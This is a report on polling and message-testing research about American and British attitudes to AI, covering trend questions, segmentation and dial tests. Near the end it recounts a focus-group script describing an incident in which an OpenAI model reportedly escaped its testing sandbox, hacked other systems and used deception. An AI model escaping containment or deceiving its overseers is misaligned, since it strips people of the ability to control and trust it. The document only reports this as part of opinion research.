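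A comparison from early 2023 suggests how much a question's design can affect the results. Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities left out that description, offered more finely graded answers, and found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities could not tell which change mattered, and the two samples also differed.

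Results also depend on whether a poll lets people say they have no opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) records telephone respondents who don't know how to answer as "no answer", unless it has offered everyone "not sure" as a choice. About 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival. In an online poll for a campaign group a year earlier, 20% chose "unsure" when asked whether AI could be used dangerously.

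Some answers vary less with the wording. Support for a pause in AI research, for example, was 51% in Rethink Priorities' survey, which mentioned the arguments of both sides, and 58% to 61% in YouGov's. An opinion that someone forms during an interview may be a reasonable guide to how they would first react if the subject came up at home, but it is a poor guide to what they will think after hearing a month of argument.

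### Telephone and online samples

The published margin of error, usually two to four points, covers only chance variation in who is selected, not the possibility that the people who answer differ from the public in their views. YouGov selects respondents from a panel of volunteers and gives more weight to under-represented groups, such as the young or non-voters. Weighting works if the volunteers think like other people of the same age, education and politics. But people who enjoy online surveys might be more comfortable with technology than other people, or might have read more about its dangers.

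Rethink Priorities also used volunteers, from the website Prolific, and checked for this bias. Its respondents who seldom used the internet tended to be more concerned about AI, but weighting them to match their share of the population hardly changed the results. About 7% of Americans never went online, too few to change a national figure much unless their views were extreme.

Telephone polls can reach those people, but respondents have to talk to a stranger, which may make them less willing to sound frightened. They also hear the answer choices instead of reading them, and Pew slightly rewords its online questions for the telephone. The three autumn polls can't show how much these differences matter, because no two of them asked the same question. Their strongest answers came within five points of one another despite the different methods, which is somewhat reassuring, although errors in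 opposite directions could have produced the same result.

### Polls paid for by campaigners and industry

Sponsors can influence a poll's results by choosing the question, so they seldom need to falsify anything. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) from Demand Progress, an American campaign group, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". It found that 63% said yes. The question itself gave examples of dangers to any respondents who had never thought of them.

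The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person who expects companies to install proper safeguards can agree with that and still feel safe. The AI Policy Institute, which publishes many polls, says in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) that it aims to educate politicians and the public about an urgent need. For that report, it surveyed likely voters in politically competitive places, so the results do not describe all Americans.

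AI companies commission surveys as well. For Google's survey *Our Life With AI*, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 people in 21 countries in the autumn of 2025, including about 1,000 in Britain. Ipsos also did the fieldwork for Reuters in 2023 and for ABC and The Washington Post in 2026, so readers can learn little about who commissioned a poll from the name of the firm that ran it. Rethink Priorities belongs to a movement that wants people to take extinction seriously, but it published some of the lowest figures.

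## American and British attitudes before September 2026

Wording affects answers so strongly that comparing two different polls is a poor way to find out whether opinion has changed. A trend question, which a pollster repeats in the same words, is much better. Few exist for AI, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*. Those that do show that Americans were more negative about AI in the summer of 2026 than before ChatGPT, though the results seem to differ on when the change happened. The change looks smaller in Britain.

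### When American opinion soured

The longest American survey series appears in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Every year since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results from its surveys with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked a similar question about people's day-to-day lives in April 2025 and March 2026.

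Only one of the four series is about extinction. For it, YouGov (2025) has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI?* reported the result from late 2024.

| Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
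| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |

Pew's surveys show that opinion of AI worsened between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. Gallup's show that it improved after 2023 and then worsened again. Quinnipiac's show a steep rise in negative opinion in less than a year.

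Part of the disagreement comes from when each series starts. Quinnipiac first asked its question in April 2025, when Gallup's and YouGov's figures were at or near their lowest. Without a Quinnipiac result from 2023, we can't tell whether 55% is a new high or a return to an earlier level.

The answer choices also affect the results. Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited, so someone who was slightly more concerned in 2023 and thoroughly alarmed in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that in 2026. Quinnipiac offered only good or harm, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or give no opinion. The share giving no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. The rise in the share expecting more harm may therefore be due more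 to undecided people forming a view than to enthusiasts changing their minds.

Pew's flat national figure also combines different trends among younger and older adults. Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Among younger adults it kept rising, and June 2026 was the first time a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited.

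The four series could all fit a history in which Americans became more worried in 2023, relaxed a little over the next year or so, and became more worried again from early 2025. On this reading, Pew's figures show the same pattern faintly, although differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Answers to another YouGov question support the rise in worry from early 2025. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June.

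The fear of extinction followed a similar path. The 46% figure from April 2023 is fairly reliable, because YouGov got it twice that month with different questionnaires. In the first, YouGov reminded people of technology leaders' fears before asking about extinction. In the second, it left out the reminder, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. The fall to 36% by late 2024 is too large to be chance, but the rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 is of borderline statistical significance with samples of about 1,100.

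Some of this fear may not be specific to AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, though the question didn't name one.

Americans have mostly become more pessimistic about jobs as well. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79%, and Quinnipiac's figure, with no time limit, rose from 56% to 70%. But in YouGov's surveys, the share of American workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Fear for jobs therefore doesn't easily explain why other attitudes were getting worse at that point, though it may have contributed later.

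### Britain

Britain has many surveys about AI, but few repeat the same question over time. The government's technology department, DSIT, has run a regular tracker, and published the fourth wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, in December 2024. In that wave, 43% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 33% expected a negative one, and 20% were neutral. The trade news site UKAuthority headlined its report *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI*.

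The previous wave's results were very different, with 14% positive, 25% negative and 58% neutral, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*. So many Britons are unlikely to have stopped being neutral between two waves, so the two reports probably grouped the answers differently. If they did, these figures can't show a trend.

Other British polls from the same period also found both hope and worry. In a 2024 Public First survey of more than 2,000 adults, more people thought AI would make things better than worse for them, the economy and society. Their most common feeling about AI was curiosity, but 66% thought it was likely to increase unemployment, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024).

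The surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem gloomier. Ipsos questioned 3,727 adults in the early summer of 2025 for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* (2025). In that survey, 38% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, also titled *What the UK thinks about AI* (2025). In April 2026 the polling firm Opinium polled the public for King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026). Only 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity, 39% disagreed, and 41% said they were afraid of it, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

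The surveys covered different questions, so their results don't show whether Britons turned against AI after 2024. People might have given the same spread of answers if they had answered all the questions on one day.

Two repeated questions are better evidence. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) shows that the share of Britons who thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The share who said such products excited them fell by eight points in the last year, to 29%. But the decline was not steady, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses earlier Ipsos data, shows that the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by five points between 2022 and 2025.

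The other repeated question comes from a study by King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK. The share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose slightly, from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a report by the Greek news site To Thema Online. The share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. More strikingly, 42% of people said they deliberately limited their use of AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Most of them did so because of concerns about privacy and security rather than anything like an AI takeover.

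The largest British survey is new, so it has no trend yet. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses completed the government questionnaire, and DSIT (2026) published the results in July. Their views were more moderate than headlines about deep fear suggest. Asked to rate AI's overall effect on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), 58% chose a number from 4 to 7, while only 8% chose 1 and 2% chose 10.

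When the same people picked risks from a list, 74% chose inaccurate information, 69% privacy and security, 64% the spread of false information and 63% the loss of jobs. Only 3% had no concerns. These answers resemble the mix of risks in news coverage, where societal and legal harms also came far ahead of extinction.

DSIT also asked whom people trusted for accurate information about science and technology. Three quarters trusted university scientists at least a fair amount, and 38% trusted ministers or members of parliament. If experts' warnings failed to move the British public before 2026, general distrust of scientists is unlikely to be the reason.

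### Comparing the two countries

Very few surveys have asked the same question in both countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and placed the United States, but not Britain, in the most worried group, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries asked instead whether products and services using AI made people nervous. In Britain 62% said yes, against an average of 50%, and Ipsos grouped Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as the anxious English-speaking countries. Americans may be somewhat more worried than Britons, but both countries are among the more worried internationally.

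The most comparable American and British polling questions on trust in government are about regulating AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to do so in February 2026, up from 62% in 2024. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, which covers an older British poll, reports that only 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters had confidence in government to do so.

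AI companies fare little better. In the same Pew survey, 59% of Americans lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In an Ipsos survey, 37% of Britons trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The Ipsos question was narrower, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the countries.

People in both countries expect AI to take work from others more than from themselves. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs worried that AI would make their own job obsolete. Some years earlier, YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics* found that 62% of British workers expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, while 25% thought machines would come to dominate their own line of work. In 2026, King's College London's *Public have more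 fear than hope on AI and future of work* found that about six in ten Britons still expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created.

Large majorities in both countries want more regulation. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier. King's found that two thirds of Britons wanted AI companies closely regulated even if this slowed development. The results can't be used to compare the strength of demand in the two countries, because only the British question mentioned a drawback to regulation.

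*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the second survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, found that 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first survey.

### Who is worried

Two Quinnipiac University polls show which groups of Americans became more negative about AI between April 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the share of each group who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

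| Group | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| Men | 37% | 49% | +12 |
| Women | 51% | 61% | +10 |
| Generation Z (adults born from 1997) | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| Baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) | 51% | 58% | +7 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Household income $100,000 to $200,000 | 37% | 55% | +18 |
| Household income over $200,000 | 30% | 41% | +11 |
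| White-collar workers | 36% | 50% | +14 |
| Blue-collar workers | 54% | 59% | +5 |
| Say they know a great deal about AI | 31% | 54% | +23 |
| Say they know hardly anything about AI | 51% | 61% | +10 |

Poorer Americans were already negative in 2025 and barely changed. Opinion changed most among people who were better off, worked in offices or said they knew a lot about AI. Some of these groups are small, and only about 200 people in each poll said they knew a great deal, so the exact size of their 23-point change is uncertain. But the differences between white-collar and blue-collar workers and between income groups fit the same pattern.

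This is roughly where Geoffrey Miller expected a backlash to start, since he thought AI would threaten office jobs first. The share of white-collar workers who worried that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 25% to 32%, compared with a rise from 20% to 22% among blue-collar workers. Still, most white-collar workers were not worried about their own jobs, so many of those who expected more harm than good from AI must have been worried about something else.

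Young Americans used to be less negative about AI than the public as a whole, but are now more negative. In 2023, Gallup found that 30% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, ten points below the national figure. By 2026 it was 47%, eight points above. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Younger adults were still more likely to use ChatGPT, with 57% of those under 50 using it, compared with 28% of older adults.

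Age matters more when people are asked about extinction than when they are asked about AI in general. When Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI, 78% of Generation Z and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned. But even in April 2023, when young adults were relatively relaxed about AI in general, 60% of those under 30 were concerned that it would end the human race, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. The age groups were equally worried about nuclear weapons and world war, so the gap was not due to young people fearing every catastrophe more.

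Young people's attitudes to AI are less clear-cut in Britain, where some are probably both optimistic and worried. University students in the King's survey were much more optimistic than the general public, with 43% calling AI positive for humanity. The other King's study found that Generation Z used AI more than millennials or baby boomers did, but was also more likely to see more risks than benefits and to limit its use deliberately. Young Britons and millennials more often chose "confident" and "excited" to describe their feelings, while baby boomers more often chose "angry" and "nervous".

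Women are more worried than men in both countries. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 44% of American women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. Among British women in the King's survey, 18% agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed.

People who use AI a lot like it better. In April 2025, 74% of Americans who used AI tools very often expected more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 20% of those who never used them. But the public became no less worried as the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026. Perhaps people who already liked AI were quicker to take it up, in which case their attitude would explain their use more than the reverse.

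Frequent users were also more afraid of extinction, at least in April 2023. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI had this concern, compared with 36% of all adults. Age may explain part of this, because young people both use AI more and fear extinction more. Zaller's mainstream effect may explain some of the rest, since these groups are the most likely to have heard the warnings.

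### AI experts and the public

In 2024 Pew asked the American public and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It found the experts mostly through AI conference programmes, and published the comparison in April 2025.

| | AI experts | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
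| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The public tends to be less optimistic than experts about AI in general, although campaigners often describe alarmed experts trying to wake a complacent public. The experts in Pew's survey were more than three times as likely as the public to expect a good outcome for the country. There was a similar divide over genetically modified food, which most scientists considered safe and most Americans did not.

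The experts who answered don't represent the whole profession, and many of them earn their living from AI. The comparison also didn't cover extinction, and an expert can be excited about AI while believing there is a real chance that it causes extinction. Still, the comparison is a problem for anyone who relies on expert authority to persuade people about extinction, because a member of the public who asked a typical AI researcher about the technology would probably come away less worried.

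However, experts and the public agreed about regulation and about the companies. Most of both groups would have supported a campaign for stronger rules. The difference between men and women also appeared among the experts, so knowing more about the technology evidently doesn't remove it. Among the experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

### What the warnings of 2023 to 2025 changed

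The jump in Pew's figures came between its surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023, and the best-known warnings appeared in the spring between them. But in those months millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time and read about cheating, misinformation and lost jobs. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and a person could become more concerned about that without hearing any warning about extinction. YouGov's question would be a better test, but its first result came after the open letter, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

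By late 2024, concern about extinction had fallen by about ten points, while Pew's measure of general concern had fallen by only one. Zaller's account of survey answers would predict this pattern, because a reason for worry comes to mind less easily when people have stopped hearing about it. The pattern also partly supports Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that the alarm of 2023 had come too early, though more than a third of Americans were still concerned about extinction at the lowest point.

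The warnings of late 2025 can't have started the second increase in worry, because YouGov recorded it between December 2024 and June 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September. The book, the October statement and the sponsored videos of 2025 and 2026 may have helped to keep it going, but YouGov's readings on extinction stop in June 2025, before most of the video campaign had begun. The increases that Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded in 2026 were about harm in general, and their results on jobs moved in the same direction.

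## Market research on audiences and messages

Polls can measure how many people are worried about AI, but they don't show campaigners which of those people might sign a petition or what to say to them. To find out, campaigners have borrowed two methods from marketing. Segmentation sorts a population into groups with similar attitudes, to decide whom to address and how. Message testing shows people different wordings or arguments to find out which works best. Four studies applied one or both methods to AI between June 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, warnings about extinction or runaway AI did worse than most warnings about more immediate harms. Another found that American conservatives took the larger danger from AI seriously only after they heard about a real incident.

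### Sorting people into groups

Supporters of segmentation think it is a mistake to write for an imaginary average citizen. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI and driving safety, argues that risk communicators should first identify the distinct audiences that exist. The best-known segmentation is Yale University's Six Americas, which groups Americans by their attitudes to climate change.

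In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to create urgency about AI and encourage people to act, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It showed them fifteen pairs of opposite statements and asked them to place themselves on a scale between the two statements in each pair.

Answers to such questions overlap, since someone who expects AI to destroy jobs probably also expects it to hurt the economy. Seismic therefore used principal component analysis, which combines overlapping answers into a few uncorrelated scores, so that a topic with many questions does not dominate the result. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in people's answers.

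Seismic then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping clouds of people. A computer adjusts the centre, size and shape of each cloud until the clouds fit the data as well as possible, and works out each person's probability of belonging to each one. Adding clouds improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Seismic used the Bayesian information criterion (lower is better):

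BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L is the likelihood of the observed answers under the model, k is the number of quantities estimated, and n is the number of respondents. With 10,000 respondents, each extra quantity has to raise log L by about 4.6 to be worth including. Applying this rule gave twenty groups. Seismic put each person in their most probable group, so someone who only just fitted a group has the same label as a typical member.

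Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) singles out five of its twenty groups: Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Seismic selected them because their members were more likely to take civic action and either worried more about some aspect of AI or saw their jobs as more exposed to it. According to the report, activism on AI will start in these groups. But Seismic chose them partly for their activism, so the survey can't show that worry about AI made them active or that AI will be their next cause.

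Trippenbach and colleagues describe two of the groups in more detail. Tech-Positive Urbanites are well educated, use AI heavily and mostly have mid-level office jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The Guardians are older and richer, lean to the left on social issues, and often vote and sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about the world future generations will live in. Of this group, 57% worried about AI making decisions in war, and 60% thought there was too little regulation.

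The survey also found that people rated AI last among the problems listed, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. War, climate change, mental health and unemployment all ranked higher, and biosecurity and pandemics came just above AI. People expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity, although experts warn that it could help someone design a pandemic. The post suggests that respondents may have been thinking of the next COVID.

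Concern was much higher when Seismic asked about particular effects of AI. Sixty percent of people were concerned about AI replacing human relationships, and 57% about mass unemployment. About two thirds of parents said they would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. These results don't rank extinction against other dangers, but a separate test did so four months later.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

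*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, gave psychological reasons to expect indifference to extinction. Its authors work for Seismic, for the campaign agency Blue State and for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The acknowledgements name no funder. The authors want laws that reduce catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction look like a weak message. However, Seismic had already built its public case around jobs and relationships, and the test supported that strategy.

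In the paper's data on Google searches, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but even then they were rare. An international summit on AI safety that November barely affected them. Searches about AI and suicide rose much more after reports of individual deaths, such as those in August 2025 about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This fits the paper's argument, but the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that fear of death makes people avoid warnings about AI.

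On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested eighteen messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered fifteen questions, and each question showed four of the messages at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score one is:

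score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that 1,050 choices put first and 700 put last would score 0.1.

| Theme | Result | Who responded to it most, or ranked it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with little difference between the three messages | People aged 65 and over, and women |
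| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk ranked last "across all demographics", but in the results most groups ranked the theme last or second to last, and the youngest adults ranked it fourth. That is consistent with YouGov's 2023 finding that young Americans feared extinction by AI more than older ones did.

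MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. In every question people must pick one winner and one loser, so some messages will score below zero even if all eighteen are persuasive, and some will score above zero even if none are. The researchers did not ask people's opinions before and after they saw the messages, or compare them with a group that saw none. The test therefore has no effect size in the usual sense, and can't show how many people a warning of extinction would move to act.

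Three short messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored badly enough to pull down the whole theme, while the other two averaged zero. A better or worse message about extinction might have changed that theme's score just as much, though probably not enough to bring it level with jobs.

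The jobs theme may also be weaker than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The messages that market researchers test can be false. In the project that produced *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and measured how far the claim moved voters towards Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that no credible research supports that number. Blue Rose's report linked AI to the cost of living, and found that 79% of Americans worried that the government had no plan for industries that AI displaces. ITIF complained that the report led with the 69% who thought superintelligent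 AI would be mostly harmful, and buried a nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future.

### Six British mindsets and five messages

The most detailed British study, *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), found a similar weakness in warnings about runaway AI, though its numbers could be read another way. It reports that philanthropic donors paid for the work and had no influence on its questions or findings. Daniel Stone, who runs the research group Diffusion, says he wanted to help any government build a majority for good decisions about AI, but he also advises campaigners to present American technology billionaires as the villain and strong independent rules as the answer.

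YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for Diffusion between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The analysis left out people who would not give their ethnicity or education, which reduced the effective sample to 2,774. Diffusion then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people who answer questions in similar patterns, to divide respondents into six "mindsets". It chose six partly because the statistics supported that number and partly because the groups were easy to interpret.

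| Mindset | Share of adults | Have used AI tools | Concerned about AI's future | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 31% | 83% | Mostly over 55, many retired |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 52% | 97% | Older, more often women, very distrustful of government |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 81% | 27% | Mostly men, content with the pace of AI |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% | 81% | In professional households, critical of government |
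| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 83% | 46% | Younger, trust government, want rules |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 44% | 62% | Often unsure what they think |

Among the three mindsets that use AI most, the share who are concerned about it ranges from 27% to 81%, so how much people use AI is a poor guide to how much they worry about it. Diffusion's *UK Compass* says the mindsets predict policy views and voting better than any demographic characteristic. This is unsurprising for policy views, because Diffusion used opinions about AI to define the groups.

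In a dial test, respondents listened to recordings of five messages in random order. As they listened, they showed how persuasive they found each message by moving a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. Afterwards they gave each message a considered rating.

| Message | What it asked for | Average score after ten seconds | Alarmed Populists' rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies should get consent and pay before using people's work | 61.8 | 84 |
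| Workers | Workers and unions should have a say | 61.9 | 79 |
| Independent regulator | A regulator should be able to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 79 |
| Long-term | Safeguards should keep AI under human control and prevent runaway risks | 53.9 | 77 |
| Innovation and growth | Flexible rules should make Britain a leader in trusted AI | 62.5 | 61 |

The long-term message started lowest and finished lowest, at 66.1. Diffusion concludes that it failed to engage people who don't already follow AI closely. But it finished only 2.6 points below the next-lowest message, and it gained about 12 points after the ten-second mark, more than the workers, regulator or innovation messages did. On reflection, most groups rated it much higher, and the innovation message had the lowest overall rating, 67.1.

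A low score on the dial is also ambiguous, because the listener may be unconvinced or may dislike what the message describes. When the workers message described corporations replacing British staff, scores fell below 50 in two mindsets, and Diffusion concluded that listeners disliked the prospect, not the message. But it interpreted low scores for the long-term message as a lack of concern. Both interpretations may be right, but the scores alone can't confirm them.

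Other parts of the survey suggest that Britons fear catastrophes more than the dial test implies. The survey listed fourteen AI risks, and 32% of respondents were extremely concerned about AI taking control of nuclear weapons, compared with 29% about AI replacing low-paid jobs. Diffusion also tested two arguments for regulation, one about an AI takeover and one about wealth, against a pro-innovation argument. Both won easily, and the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups.

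People may have been frightened by these dangers without expecting them. Diffusion found that they thought AI control of nuclear weapons less likely than the loss of privacy or low-paid jobs. In April 2026 it held five focus groups with a total of 48 people. In one group, several participants dismissed the idea of losing control of AI. One compared it to the scare over computers in the year 2000, and another said people could simply pull out the plug. Elsewhere, a retired man compared AI to "a God that could destroy our whole society". Focus groups show how people reason, but they include too few people to measure how common a view is.

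### A real incident

If people reject warnings of catastrophe because the warnings sound implausible, giving evidence should help more than changing the subject. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes something close to a test of this. Engagious held dial-test focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. The report does not identify who paid for the research or give the number of participants. It is plainly meant for people who want AI regulation, since it sets out the most persuasive case for "safety guardrails".

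The script began with problems people already recognised, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described future dangers, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or dominate others, or AI itself threatening humanity. It finished with six policies, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

The July script cited Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to support its warning of catastrophe. This was an elite cue, a signal from a public figure that people can use instead of studying an issue themselves. Liberals found this cue fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

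For August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the script, an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed environment for testing), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable effect, saying dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

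Engagious also changed its script between the rounds. In August it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. So the incident may not explain the whole difference, and nobody can say how large the difference was without knowing the number of participants.

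Still, the result fits poorly with the theory that reminders of death make people turn away. By that theory, a vivid, real example should have made the threat feel closer and the avoidance stronger, yet people became more willing to consider the threat. The result fits better with the other part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example.

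Conservatives grudgingly came to accept regulation, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A rival script promising better health, more food and a stronger economy did poorly in both camps, although a better-written script might have changed that result.

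### What people raise themselves

In April 2026, YouGov had an AI system interview 1,184 Americans about what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Participants answered up to twelve questions in their own words, whereas dial tests and rankings measure reactions to other people's words. The participants came from YouGov's own panel and had agreed to chat with an AI, and YouGov warns that they do not represent the country. YouGov named the commercial product behind the interviewer, so the study also served as a product demonstration.

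Software sorted what they said into thirteen themes. The most common was AI's usefulness in everyday life, which 63% mentioned. Corporate responsibility came up in 32% of interviews, jobs and the economy in 29%, and long-term existential risk in 20%. Existential risk had the most negative tone of any theme, at 2.5 out of 10, and people who raised it returned to it nearly six times on average.

Twenty percent is a lot of spontaneous talk about a subject that supposedly leaves people cold, but it doesn't measure how often extinction comes to mind in ordinary life. The theme was broad, covering AI used as a weapon and changes in who holds power as well as the end of humanity. YouGov's own example is a man over 55 who expected AI to affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which he could have said without thinking of extinction. People also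 knew in advance that they would be talking about AI.

### Whether nearer worries lead to fear of extinction

Campaigners who open with jobs or children often hope that their audience will go on to worry about extinction. None of these studies measured whether a person who becomes more worried about jobs then becomes more worried about extinction.

Americans who are concerned about bias and privacy in AI also tend to think that AI poses significant danger. In the survey *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, respondents rated their agreement with several positions on AI from −3 to +3, and the first view scored 1.4 and the second 1.2. One worry may lead to another, or some people may distrust AI in general. If the cause is general distrust, a message about jobs would not necessarily affect what anyone thinks about extinction.

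Engagious offers the most direct evidence. In July, conservatives who heard about AI's present-day problems still found a catastrophe implausible, although the firm had expected those problems to give a speaker the credibility to introduce catastrophic risks. Talk of jobs may have made people more willing to listen, but they found the warnings of catastrophe believable only with the incident.

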